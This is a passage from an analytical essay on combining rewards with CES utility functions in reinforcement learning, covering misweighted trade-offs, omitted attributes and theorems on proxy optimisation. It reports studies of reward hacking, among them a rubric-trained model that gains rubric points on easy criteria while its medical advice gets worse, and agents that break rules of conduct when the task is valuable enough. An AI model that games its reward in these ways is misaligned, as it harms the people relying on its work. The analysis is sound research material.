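Fines can make an agent's return negative, and the CES formula then doesn't work for most values of ρ. Wei and colleagues therefore applied the formula separately to the gains and to the sizes of the losses, then subtracted the result for losses from the result for gains. For a given total, the resulting reward is higher when gains are equal and lower when losses are equal.

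With equal weights and ρ = 0.5, the score is −(0.5 × √10)² = −2.5 if one agent loses 10 points and the other loses nothing, and −5 if both lose 5. The total loss is the same, but an agent maximizing this score prefers that one of them bear all of it. For gains of the same size, the scores are 2.5 and 5, so it prefers to share. The preference flips because CES with ρ below 1 gives an unequal basket a lower number than an equal one with the same total, and the minus sign on losses reverses that ranking.

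If one agent gains 10 and the other loses 10, the two parts cancel and the score is 0, the same as if nothing had happened. A reward meant to discourage inequality therefore does not penalize one agent for taking 10 points from the other.

It probably did little harm in these experiments. Returns were negative mainly at the start of training, when untrained agents fined each other at random, and all the agents soon stopped doing this. But it would matter a great deal if the agents had to divide costs or debts.

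*Scalarization via utility functions in multi-objective optimization* (2024) handles negative quantities differently, setting CES utility to minus infinity whenever any quantity is negative. This is reasonable for choosing from a list that includes some acceptable options. It would be a poor reward for an untrained agent, which would get the same score for losing one point as for losing a hundred and so couldn't learn to lose less.

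In *[Re] FairDICE*, Adema, Galliamov and colleagues (2026) tested a better repair, which its inventors had proposed in reply to a reviewer. It scores each quantity x as ln x when x is at least 1 and as −0.5(x − 2)² + 0.5 when x is lower. The two pieces meet with the same height and slope, and the curve bends downwards everywhere, so the agent prefers equal shares of losses as well as gains.

| Change for the two agents | Separate gains and losses, ρ = 0.5 | Sum of piecewise logarithms |
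|---|---|---|
| −10 and 0 | −2.5 | −73 |
| −5 and −5 | −5 | −48 |

Adema and colleagues tested this curve on two simulated walking robots whose rewards were sometimes negative, and found that it worked about as well as the ordinary logarithm did on rescaled rewards. However, the curve no longer has a constant elasticity of substitution, and the designer has to choose units because the curve changes shape at 1.

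### A language model's harmlessness reward

Maura-Rivero and colleagues also had to handle negative scores, since a reward model can give any number. They trained Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They had fitted both to a public Anthropic dataset in which people compared pairs of chatbot answers. Developers commonly add such scores, so an answer that scores 4 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness gets the same reward as one that scores 1 for each.

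To avoid this, they transformed the harmlessness score r before adding it to the helpfulness score. Above a threshold τ, r becomes the isoelastic utility of r − τ + 1, shifted to start at zero. Below τ, it becomes k(r − τ), a line with slope k. After a search, they settled on τ = 0, k = 2 and the logarithm, which is the isoelastic curve at ρ = 0. A positive score therefore becomes ln(r + 1), and a negative score is doubled. The two answers above now get 4 − 4 = 0 and 1 + 0.69 = 1.69.

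The method takes its name from the Inada conditions, a set of assumptions in economics about the shape of utility functions. One of these is that the first crumb of bread has unlimited marginal value to someone who has none. The transformed reward doesn't meet this condition because its slope is never more than 2, which avoids the trouble that unlimited slopes cause in training. The threshold is more of a problem. A reward model trained on comparisons has an arbitrary zero point, so anyone using a different reward model would have to look for the threshold again.

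A larger model, Gemma 2 27B, then compared the answers with those of a model trained on the plain sum. Excluding ties, the transformed version won 75% of the harmlessness comparisons and 52% of the helpfulness comparisons. With ties included, it won 34% of the harmlessness comparisons, lost 11% and tied 55%. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026) presented the same results in a workshop version of the paper.

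They also removed the curve and the extra penalty one at a time. The table shows the percentage of all comparisons that each version won, tied and lost against the plain sum, calculated from their win and tie rates.

| Harmlessness reward | Harmlessness: won, tied, lost | Helpfulness: won, tied, lost |
|---|---|---|
| Curve and double penalty | 34, 55, 11 | 42, 19, 39 |
| Double penalty only | 31, 52, 17 | 50, 16, 34 |
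| Curve only | 16, 82, 2 | 4, 45, 51 |

Without the curve, the model was slightly less harmless and slightly more helpful. If we count a tie as half a win and average the two qualities, this version scores 58% and the full method 56.5%. The isoelastic curve, which came from economics, therefore made little difference. The double penalty mattered much more, and any designer might have thought of it without reading about utility functions.

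It is odd that removing the penalty hurt helpfulness so badly. Maura-Rivero and colleagues traced the drop to answers that dodged the question, but a model penalized less for harmful answers should have less reason to dodge. Chance may be part of the explanation. Their standard errors are about what 2,000 test questions would produce on their own, so they don't seem to include variation between training runs. A few repeated runs would show whether the result is real.

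The judge is the other weak point, because Maura-Rivero and colleagues chose the parameters by their win rates, and the judge may rate the resulting answers higher than people would. They also print some answers for readers to compare. Asked for ideas about what makes up a culture, the model trained on the plain sum offered compliments, a smiley and repeated disclaimers that it was not a doctor, while the model trained with the new method talked about community and belonging. The examples favour the new method, but they are a small selection, and both models were tiny by current standards.

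The experiment used its human data for the two reward models. Nobody asked people how much extra helpfulness would make up for a harmful answer, which is the trade-off the penalty and the curve are supposed to represent.

### Multiplying the scores

A designer can also combine all the rewards in one nonlinear function. *C-MORAL* (2026) trains a language model to modify molecules, improving some chemical properties while keeping others stable. Each property gets a score, and the reward is the geometric mean of the scores, which is CES at ρ = 0 with equal weights. The paper uses this instead of an ordinary average to encourage meeting all the requirements together, and describes it as a continuous approximation of the minimum.

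The approximation is loose. If three properties score 1 and the fourth scores 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.78, the geometric mean is 0.56, the reward with ρ = −10 is 0.11, and the minimum is 0.1. The geometric mean stops the model from ignoring a property altogether, because a single score of zero makes the whole reward zero, but a low score above zero reduces the reward much less than it would with ρ = −10.

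### Fairness between objectives

Research on multi-objective reinforcement learning uses equal-weight CES under other names, such as the generalised p-mean, where p is our ρ. Another version is α-fairness, which sums isoelastic utilities. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) writes it as a generalised mean, with α = 1 − ρ. The case ρ = 0 is called Nash welfare.

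In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Tian and Peng (2022) proved that even approximately maximising expected Nash welfare is computationally intractable, including in problems small enough to write out as a table. But they also adapted Q-learning, a standard training algorithm, to this objective, and in their experiments the adapted algorithm achieved higher Nash welfare than methods based on weighted sums.

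Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FairDICE*, trained agents from recorded behaviour alone. One test used a building with four rooms and three goals, each a separate objective. An agent that maximised the sum of the three returns went mostly to the nearest goal. An agent that maximised Nash welfare visited all three about equally often, and its total return was only 5% lower. On a fairness index that runs from a third to 1 for three objectives, the Nash welfare agent scored 0.996 and the other scored 0.5.

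They also reported good results on simulated walking robots, but these were wrong. When the method imitates recorded actions, it is supposed to give more weight to those that serve the objective. Adema and colleagues found that the code for the robots multiplied two lists of different shapes, which produced a full grid of products instead of one product per action. Adding up the grid gave every action the same weight, so the agents simply copied the recordings and the welfare function had no effect on them. The original researchers confirmed the error.

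Nobody had noticed the error because the copied behaviour was already fairly balanced and scored well. The error also made the method look robust, since changing its main setting, the penalty for departing from the recordings, had no effect on the results. In the corrected version this setting mattered a lot, and most values gave worse results than plain copying. On one dataset the corrected method clearly beat copying, and on most of the others it did about as well as copying once tuned. The results for the four rooms held up, and Adema and colleagues reproduced them exactly with the original code.

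An agent can therefore score well on a fairness measure even if its fairness reward has no effect on its behaviour. The best way to check for this is to change the reward and see whether the behaviour changes. Wei and colleagues did this by varying ρ in Cleanup, so I find their result on equal sharing more convincing than their result in Harvest.

A small change in ρ can also change behaviour a great deal. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, looked for small sets of policies that would include a good one for every value of ρ up to 1. Their method works because a generalised mean never falls as ρ rises. Suppose a policy scores 9 at ρ = −1, and the best score any policy can reach at ρ = 0.5 is 10. Between those values, the policy must score at least 9 and no policy can score more than 10, so it is within 10% of the best throughout. The algorithm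 moves up through the values of ρ and adds a new policy whenever the current one no longer meets the chosen standard.

In the three test problems, ten or fewer policies were enough to get within about 1% of the best available welfare at every value of ρ tested. In a maternal health programme in India that decides which women receive a phone call from a health worker, a single policy achieved at least 94% of the best available welfare whatever the value of ρ. In a simulated taxi service with four routes, the minimum for a single policy was only 66%.

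## How much is lost when the fitted trade-offs are wrong?

The taxi policies all counted the same four routes and differed only in how they traded them off against each other. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth distinguishes proxies like these, which include everything that matters but combine it with the wrong formula, from proxies that leave something out. For CES functions, we can calculate exactly how much is lost by using the wrong formula.

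### Five proxies and one budget

Suppose the agent has 100 units of money to spend on the resident's food and heating over the winter. Food costs 1 per unit and heating costs 4. The resident's true utility is CES with equal weights and ρ = −1, which equals 2 × food × heating / (food + heating). The designer has the weights right but may have the wrong ρ.

Under the demand rule with equal weights, the agent buys 4^σ units of food for each unit of heating. At ρ = 0.5, σ is 2, so it buys 16 units of food per unit of heating. This bundle costs 16 + 4 = 20, so the agent can afford five of them, or 80 units of food and 5 of heating.

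| ρ in the proxy | Food | Heating | Proxy reward | True utility | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 5 | 31.25 | 9.4 | 58% |
| 0 | 50 | 12.5 | 25 | 20 | 10% |
| −1 (correct) | 33.3 | 16.7 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 0% |
| −∞ (perfect complements) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10% |

Maximising the proxy with ρ = 0.5 is worse than buying 20 units of each good without optimising. Moving from the equal split to the basket that maximises the proxy raises the proxy reward from 20 to 31.25 but lowers true utility from 20 to 9.4.

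Neth defines two measures of such damage. *Ideal proxy loss* is how far the result falls short of the best feasible outcome, here 22.2 − 9.4 = 12.8. *Actual proxy loss* is how far it falls short of the status quo. If the household already has 20 units of each good, this loss is 20 − 9.4 = 10.6. If it has 90 units of food and 2.5 of heating, worth only 4.9, the same bad proxy makes the resident better off.

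We can also express the loss in money. Doubling every quantity doubles CES utility, so an agent with the correct ρ could have reached a utility of 9.4 with a budget of 42. The agent with the wrong ρ therefore wastes 58 of its 100 units. This figure depends only on how the resident ranks baskets, so it would be the same if we measured utility on a logarithmic scale.

Small errors in the fitted trade-offs do little harm. With ρ = −0.5 instead of −1, the agent buys 38.7 units of food and 15.3 of heating, and the resident loses about 1%. The loss is small because moving a little money from one good to the other hardly changes true utility near the best basket.

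### Equal prices hide the error

If heating also cost 1, an agent with any ρ below 1 would buy 50 units of each good, because the price ratio would be 1 and 1^σ is always 1. This is the best basket for the resident, so the designer could not detect a wrong ρ by testing the agent at these prices.

The error starts to matter as heating gets more expensive. With ρ = 0.5 in the proxy, the resident loses 0.5% if the price of heating rises by 10%, 22% if it doubles, 58% if it quadruples and 84% if it rises tenfold. Only the feasible set changes between these cases, while the reward function stays the same.

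The error can also go unnoticed at other prices, because many combinations of ρ and weights fit purchases made at a single price ratio. Suppose the data come from a period when heating cost 4, and the resident bought 33.3 units of food and 16.7 of heating. A designer who assumes ρ = 0.5 can reproduce this purchase by giving food a weight of 0.26 and heating a weight of 0.74. If the price of heating then falls to 1, the agent buys 11 units of food and 89 of heating. This leaves the resident short of food, with a utility below 20 when it could have been 50.

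### Which mistake costs more?

Now suppose the resident's true ρ is 0.5 and the designer uses −1. At the original prices, the agent buys 33.3 units of food and 16.7 of heating, which gives this resident a utility of 24.3. The maximum possible was 31.25, so the loss is 22%, compared with 58% for the opposite mistake.

The next table shows what percentage of the best achievable utility the resident gets for each combination of proxy and true ρ.

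| ρ in the proxy | True ρ = 1 | True ρ = 0.5 | True ρ = 0 | True ρ = −1 | True ρ = −∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 85 | 100 | 80 | 42 | 25 |
| 0 | 62.5 | 90 | 100 | 90 | 62.5 |
| −1 | 50 | 78 | 94 | 100 | 83 |
| −∞ | 40 | 64 | 80 | 90 | 100 |

For any two of these values of ρ, treating the goods as more substitutable than they are causes a larger loss than the reverse error. A proxy with a low ρ leads to a fairly balanced basket. An agent that assumes perfect complements chooses 20 units of each good, which gives anyone with equal weights a utility of 20, whatever their ρ. The most anyone can get from this budget is 50, so this agent never loses more than 60% of the achievable utility, while an agent that assumes perfect substitutes can lose all of it.

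However, assuming complements can cause large losses. If heating cost 9, equal quantities would be worth only 10, and a resident with ρ = 1 would lose 80%. In the table, Cobb–Douglas, which spends half the money on each good, has the smallest worst-case loss, at 37.5%.

Researchers who rule out complements by convention, as Guo and colleagues and Stanley and colleagues did, risk the mistake that causes the larger loss. The standard trade model in *ge_gravity2* (2024), which describes a software command for trade economists, also requires σ to be above 1. This assumption is reasonable for similar products from different countries, but not for food and heating.

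Kim and colleagues prove a general bound on the loss from the less harmful mistake, setting ρ too low. If the agent maximises welfare with ρ = p while the correct value is a higher number q, the loss is at most (q − p) × M × κ ln κ, where M is the largest total a good can reach and κ is the ratio of the largest total to the smallest. The bound is very loose. With totals between 10 and 60, κ is 6 and the bound is 645 × (q − p), although utility can't exceed 60. In this example, the bound is useful only if the error in ρ is below about 0.09. If a total can be zero, the bound doesn't limit the loss.

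### Weighted sums

The proxy with ρ = 1, which did worst, is a weighted sum. With equal weights, a unit of money adds 0.5 to the reward if spent on food and 0.125 if spent on heating. The agent therefore buys only food, as it did with the sum in the first household example.

No weights make the agent reliably choose the resident's best basket. The agent buys only food if the weight on food is more than a quarter of the weight on heating, and only heating if it is less. At exactly a quarter, all baskets that cost 100 tie.

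Weighted sums work better when each extra unit of heating means giving up more of the other goods than the last. The best feasible baskets then lie on a curve that bulges outwards, and some set of weights can lead the agent to each point on it. If the curve bends inwards, no fixed weights can lead the agent to the points in the dip. For this reason, *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) proposes changing the weights during training.

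Designers often use weighted sums. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, report that most of the self-driving rewards they reviewed sum terms for goals such as safety, progress and comfort. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, asked research groups how they had designed such rewards. All eight that answered had started with a linear function and adjusted it by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

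Knox and colleagues then checked the trade-offs in nine published driving rewards by comparing a car that stays parked with one that crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash the higher score. For the other two, they calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked scored higher. Even the strictest reward scored driving above staying parked at 2,000 times the crash rate they estimated for drunk 16- and 17-year-old Americans. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where crashes matter less, but the other eight were wrong by very large factors.

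Some wrong weights do harm only later in training. When Pan and colleagues trained an agent on a flying game with a reward that penalised jerky movement too little, the true reward rose at first and then fell. In a separate test, they counted this reward as harmless, along with most of their other misweighted rewards.

A valuable enough task can also outweigh any rule that has a finite weight, even in situations where people would never want an agent to break that rule. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) model an agent that chooses between completing a task and following a rule of conduct, using fixed weights and a logit rule. Suppose following the rule of conduct is worth 5 points. The agent breaks it 5% of the time if the task is worth 2 points, and 99% of the time if the task is worth 10.

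Training on rubrics raises the same problem for language models. A judge, usually another model, checks each answer against a list of criteria, and according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), the default is to sum or average the scores. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this on medical questions with a small model, Qwen3-4B. Training raised the model's score from 26.6 to 32.1 on detailed rubrics like those used in training. Its score on doctor-written criteria that weren't used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The sum gave as much credit for a reminder to drink water as for the right decision about emergency care, and the reminder was much easier to learn.

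The researchers then put the same criteria into groups and gave credit for a group only if the answer met all of its criteria. This is a nested CES function, with perfect complements inside each group and perfect substitutes between groups. Suppose a group has three independent criteria, and the model meets one 90% of the time, another 10% of the time, and the third, an easy one, never. Learning to always meet the easy criterion raises the chance of credit by only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. In a plain sum with equal weights, it would earn a third of the group's points.

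Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss on the doctors' criteria, which is good evidence that the sum caused some of that loss. The rest probably has several causes, including missing criteria, since no criterion in the training rubrics penalised an answer for burying the important advice in a long text. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a stricter rule, under which an answer that fails any essential criterion gets no reward at all.

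### A theorem about trade-offs

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies the general version of this problem. It defines a *tradeoff proxy* as a function that depends on the same attributes as true value and, like true value, is continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute. The proxy can differ from true value only in how it trades the attributes off.

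The result depends on the *frontier*, the outcomes where the agent can't raise one attribute without lowering another. They call a proxy η-catastrophic if expected true value ends up at or below η as optimisation gets stronger without limit, whatever the starting point and optimisation method. Their Theorem 6.1 states that if the feasible set is bounded, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some point on the frontier has a true value of η or less.

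One half of the proof uses the fact that a tradeoff proxy reaches its maximum on the frontier. Any outcome off the frontier has an alternative that is at least as good in every attribute and better in at least one, so it can't maximize the proxy. If the proxy is η-catastrophic, the outcomes that maximize it must therefore include a frontier point whose true value is at most η.

The other half starts from any point on the frontier. No other feasible outcome is at least as good in every attribute, so there is a gap between the feasible set and the outcomes that would be better. Cross and colleagues draw a surface through this gap that touches the feasible set only at the chosen point. On this surface, more of one attribute always means less of another, so it can serve as an indifference curve. They then score every outcome by its signed distance from the surface, measured along the direction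 in which all attributes change by equal amounts. This score increases with every attribute, and the chosen point has the highest feasible score.

One example is an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Better ingredients make customers happier but leave money for fewer meals. The agent has accurate data on both, and its value function increases with both. According to the theorem, the outcome it values most could still be the one with the most meals and no customer satisfaction.

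In the household, the frontier consists of the baskets that cost exactly 100, and their true utility ranges from 0 to 22.2. (The theorem requires utility to increase with each good everywhere. The resident's doesn't when there is no heating at all, but adding a very small weighted sum would fix this and barely change the numbers.)

Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that bad proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. To estimate that likelihood, we would need to know which value functions training tends to produce. But in the household example, a simple formula that designers use routinely can produce the theorem's worst case. A Cobb–Douglas function with a weight a on food leads the agent to buy 100a units of food and 25(1 − a) of heating, so changing this one weight can make the agent choose any frontier basket that contains both goods. A weighted sum can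 make it choose either of the baskets at the ends of the frontier, which each contain only one good.

The theorem also implies that trade-offs wouldn't matter if the resident had separate allowances for food and heating, because the frontier would then be a single basket and every tradeoff proxy would lead to it. Maximizing a tradeoff proxy also never wastes money that could buy more of something, so it can lead to the worst outcome in the whole feasible set only if that set has an unusual shape.

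### One ρ for many people

Suppose a designer builds one reward for two residents, one with ρ = 0.5 and one with ρ = −1. Each has equal weights and a budget of 100, and food and heating again cost 1 and 4. The designer could average ρ, σ or the logarithm of σ, since an average seems like a fair compromise.

| Quantity averaged | Resulting ρ | Loss for the resident with ρ = 0.5 | Loss for the resident with ρ = −1 |
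|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | −0.25 | 15% | 4% |
| σ | 0.2 | 5% | 21% |
| ln σ | 0 | 10% | 10% |

A designer can choose one of these averages without noticing. For example, fitting one demand line to both residents' purchases at the same prices gives the average of σ. Most of the loss then falls on the resident who finds it harder to do without heating.

In a larger group, a single person can make an average infinite. Someone who treats the goods as perfect substitutes makes the average σ infinite, and someone who treats them as perfect complements makes the average ρ minus infinity. The students in Andreoni and Miller's experiment included both kinds of people, so neither average would have been usable.

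The agent can use a different ρ for each of two residents with separate budgets, but it has to compromise if they share a flat and a thermostat. Kim and colleagues' experiments give some idea of how much welfare a shared policy can lose, although in their work p describes how a decision-maker balances different groups, not one person's tastes. They picked a value of p at random, found the best policy for it, and looked for the value of p at which this policy did worst. At that value, the policy achieved on average between 65% and 72% of the best available welfare, depending on the problem. Two well-chosen policies achieved at least 90% in a simulation of disaster aid and 98% in the maternal health programme, whatever the value of p. The taxi service needed three policies to reach 97%.

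Someone still has to decide which policy each person gets. Knox and colleagues point out that driving customs and the people affected differ between regions and vehicles. They suggest designing either several reward functions or a single one that takes information about the context as input.

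## What happens when the utility function leaves something out?

A reward tailored to each region or household still goes wrong if it leaves out something people there care about. The proxies in the previous section all counted both food and heating, and differed from the resident's true utility only in how they traded one for the other. Suppose instead that the designer has grocery receipts but the flat has no heating meter, so the reward counts only food. Neth calls this a *subset proxy*, because it depends on only some of the things that matter. Such proxies are common because many things are hard to measure. Governments track GDP when they care about welfare, and schools track test scores when they care about education.

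### Attributes, costs and floors

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built the model of such omissions that Neth and others start from. It describes the world as a list of numerical *attributes*, and true utility rises whenever any attribute rises. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take. A cost function, which also rises with every attribute, limits what is feasible, so at some point the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. The agent changes the world gradually until the proxy is as high as it can go, and the model assumes nothing else about the route the agent takes.

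Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care equally about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, so true utility is the sum of the four. The example caps the sum of their squares at 100 because attention and screen space are limited. Ad revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement.

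Suppose the system starts with a chronological ranking that scores 1 on revenue and engagement and 7 on the other two attributes, for a true utility of 16. As the agent moves resources to revenue and engagement, true utility rises to its maximum of 20, when all four attributes equal 5. The proxy can still increase, so the agent continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero. True utility is then 14.1, lower than the chronological ranking's 16. A proxy that counted a different pair would give the same result, because the example treats all four attributes alike. Counting three attributes would bring true utility to 17.3, and counting only one would bring it to 10.

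### Why uncounted attributes fall to their floors

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1 applies to every proxy of this kind. If the agent's path converges to a state, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its lowest possible value in that state.

To prove it, suppose the agent has settled at a state where an uncounted attribute, such as heating, is still above its floor. If the agent lowers the heating slightly, the proxy doesn't change, because heating isn't in it, but the cost falls. The agent can then increase a counted attribute, such as food, which raises the proxy. The original state therefore didn't have the highest feasible proxy score, so the agent can't have settled there. Rohin Shah, who writes the Alignment Newsletter, describes the same mechanism as the agent taking the resources that supported the forgotten attribute and using them elsewhere.

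The proof assumes that the proxy keeps rising with every counted attribute, however much of it there already is. In NeurIPS's public reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one referee complained that the result depends heavily on assumptions of this sort. If the designer counted food only up to 60 units, for example, an agent that had bought 60 would gain nothing by taking more money from heating. This reward still wouldn't protect heating, because the agent would also gain nothing by leaving it alone.

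Theorem 1 also doesn't show that anyone is worse off. If the uncounted attribute is a second brand of table salt, reducing it to zero doesn't harm the resident.

### A condition for unlimited harm

Theorem 2 adds a condition under which the neglect does harm. Neth calls this condition *Compactness*. It requires that, for every level of utility u, the states that satisfy the cost limit and have a true utility of at least u form a compact set, whether or not they meet the floors. In ordinary space, a compact set includes its boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction either exhausts the available resources or brings true utility below u.

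The theorem states that Compactness holds exactly when, for every level u, every subset proxy and every attribute it leaves out, maximising the proxy brings true utility to u or lower if that attribute's floor is low enough.

A state is acceptable if its true utility is at least u. Because the set of acceptable states is compact, one of them has the highest proxy score. Any state with a higher proxy score must therefore have true utility below u. Starting from the highest-scoring acceptable state, the agent can reach such a state by lowering an attribute the proxy omits, provided that attribute's floor is low enough, and using the freed resources to raise one the proxy includes.

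Neth gives a case where Compactness fails. Two attributes x and y may add up to at most 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy counts only y. Giving up a unit of x for a unit of y always raises true utility, so the proxy and true utility reach their maximum together. Compactness rules out trades like this, which stay worthwhile however often they are repeated. According to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, Compactness holds if utility and cost are both sums with one term per attribute, each attribute's marginal cost never drops below some positive amount, and the extra utility from spending on an attribute shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

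Theorem 2 is a stronger kind of result than the previous section's trade-off theorem. It applies to every proxy that leaves something out, whereas Cross and colleagues proved only that at least one proxy that includes everything is bad.

### Neth's two objections

Neth first objects that the harm in Theorem 2 depends on floors that may not be low enough. In his main example, true utility is x + y, states must satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, both floors are zero and the proxy includes only x. The best feasible state is about (3.32, 3.32), with a utility of 6.64. The agent ends at about (4.25, 0), with a utility of 4.25. This is a loss if the world started at (3, 3), but a gain if it started at (2, 2). Compactness holds in both cases. If the floor of y were −10 instead of zero, the agent would end with a utility of about −5.7, worse than either start.

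The same limit applies to the recommendation system, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present as an instance of Theorem 2. A sum of squares rises with an attribute only while the attribute is positive, so the example fits their model only if no attribute's floor is below zero. True utility then can't end below 14.1 when the designers count two attributes, so the reward can still do harm, but not the unlimited harm the theorem describes.

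The second objection is that Compactness excludes any utility function that is bounded below. If utility never falls below zero, the set in the definition contains every state that satisfies the cost limit. This set isn't compact, because lowering an attribute never breaks the cost limit and the definition ignores the floors. Neth replaces x + y in his example with 1/(1 + e^−(x + y)), which ranks all states in the same order but never falls below zero. The agent makes the same mistake as before, but Theorem 2 no longer applies. Neth adds that unbounded utilities cause their own problems in decisions under uncertainty, so requiring them here would be odd.

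### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth replaces Compactness with two conditions that work directly with Theorem 1. Under *Minimal Balance*, every feasible state with the highest true utility has at least one uncounted attribute above its floor. Maximising the proxy puts all the uncounted attributes at their floors, so it can't reach any of these states.

*Actual Balance* compares the outcome with the starting point instead. It requires that some uncounted attribute starts above its floor, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the start. If both conditions hold, the agent will inevitably leave things worse than it found them. In Neth's example, a university department rewards its members for the number of papers they publish. Actual Balance holds if no number of papers of minimal significance would be as good as the research the department does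 now.

| Condition | Result of maximising a subset proxy | Changes to true utility that preserve the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness | True utility ends at or below any chosen level, if an uncounted floor is low enough | Multiplying by a positive number or adding a constant |
| Minimal Balance | The agent misses the best feasible outcome | Any change that keeps the same best states |
| Actual Balance | The agent ends below the starting point | Any change that keeps the same ranking |

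The last column shows how little the two new conditions assume. Minimal Balance requires only a fact about which states are best, not a ranking of all of them. Actual Balance requires a ranking but not how much better one state is than another, which suits a fitted utility function because purchases reveal only how a person ranks baskets. A designer could test Actual Balance by asking the resident to choose between the present basket and the best one the budget allows without heating, but only if the designer has thought of heating.

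The conclusion follows almost immediately from Actual Balance, because the condition is nearly the same as assuming that the agent's final state is worse than the starting state. That isn't a flaw, but it means the hard question is whether the condition holds in a given case.

Actual Balance is also stricter than it needs to be. In the recommendation example, a state with either well-being or diversity at zero and the other three attributes at 5.8 has a utility of 17.3, which is higher than the chronological ranking's 16. Actual Balance therefore fails, even though the agent ends at only 14.1. A weaker condition would cover this case by requiring only that the start be better than every feasible state in which all the uncounted attributes are at their floors at once.

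### Leaving out one CES good

Suppose food and heating both cost 1 per unit, the budget is 100, and the household currently uses 30 units of each and leaves 40 unspent. The resident's true utility is CES with equal weights, so the present basket scores 30 whatever ρ is. The best basket is 50 units of each, which scores 50. The reward counts only food, so the agent buys 100 units of food and no heating.

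For positive ρ, the true utility of that basket is

(0.5 × 100^ρ)^(1/ρ) = 100 × (1/2)^(1/ρ)

For ρ at or below zero it is 0, because no amount of food makes up for having no heating.

| True ρ | True utility at the end | Change from the start | Minimal Balance | Actual Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | +20 | fails | fails |
| 0.8 | 42 | +12 | holds | fails |
| 0.5 | 25 | −5 | holds | holds |
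| 0.2 | 3 | −27 | holds | holds |
| 0 or less | 0 | −30 | holds | holds |

At ρ = 1, all baskets that use the whole budget are equally good, so ignoring heating loses no utility. When ρ is below 1, the agent misses the best basket. Its final basket is worse than the starting one when 100 × (1/2)^(1/ρ) is less than 30, which happens when ρ is below about 0.58. Actual Balance holds in the same range, because the agent's final basket is the best one without heating.

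The threshold of 0.58 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 2.4, so the omission can do harm even when the goods replace each other fairly easily. It does severe harm when they are complements. The threshold also depends on how much the household starts with. The agent would do harm at any ρ below 0.87 if the household started with 45 units of each good, but only below 0.30 if it started with 10 of each.

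Compactness can't cover this case because Theorem 2 requires lowering the floor of heating below zero, and CES is defined only for non-negative quantities. Extending the formula to negative quantities while keeping utility at or above zero wouldn't help, because of Neth's second objection.

A change of scale can make the theorem apply again to some of these preferences. At ρ = 0, let the attributes be the logarithms of the quantities, and let true utility be the average of these logarithms. As heating runs out, both its attribute and true utility fall without limit, and Compactness holds. If we keep these attributes but measure utility with U, Compactness fails again, because U is never negative. The resident would buy the same baskets either way, so we can't tell from the purchases whether Compactness holds. Actual Balance gives the same result on both scales.

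### What makes an omission dangerous

The resident was badly hurt when food was a poor substitute for heating, heating could fall to zero, and the agent could spend the heating money on food.

The outcome depends heavily on the minimum level of heating. If the building's frost protection always supplies m units of heating, paid for out of the same budget, the agent ends at (100 − m, m). The table shows how large m must be for the resident to end up no worse off than at the start.

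| True ρ | Heating floor needed to prevent harm |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 10 |
| −1 | 18 |
| −∞ (perfect complements) | 30 |

A single unit is enough at ρ = 0.5, but with perfect complements the frost protection has to supply as much heating as the household used before.

For the omission to cause harm, the agent must also be able to divert resources from the missing good. If heating had its own budget of 30 and the agent could spend only the other 70, it would end at (70, 30), which is no worse than the start for any ρ. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that each gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility if the agent keeps every uncounted attribute constant and the proxy is true utility with those attributes fixed at their present values.

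Economists know this problem from the design of jobs. Factory workers paid for each piece they make may neglect their machines. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* that the firm can reduce or even eliminate this problem if it can separate maintaining the machines from using them.

Sometimes the agent can't produce the good its reward counts without producing some of the one left out. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, note that effort spent on reasoning can improve both the accuracy and the coherence of a language model's answers, so coherence can improve even if the evaluation covers only accuracy. In the flat, suppose the oven gives off a tenth of a unit of heating for every unit of food. The agent then ends with 100 units of food and 10 of heating. This scores 32 at ρ = 0, slightly better than the start,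 but only 18 at ρ = −1.

Wang and Huang also consider agents that still care somewhat about what the evaluation misses. In their model, a number λ between 0 and 1 measures how much the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. An uncounted quality keeps a fraction 1 − λ of its true weight, while a counted one also gets a weight from the evaluation. They prove that uncounted qualities get too little effort under fairly general conditions, though the amount can still be large. If the evaluation gives food its true weight, only heating's weight shrinks, and with λ = 0.9 heating has a tenth of the weight of food.

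| True ρ | Basket with a tenth of the weight on heating | True utility | True utility with no weight on heating |
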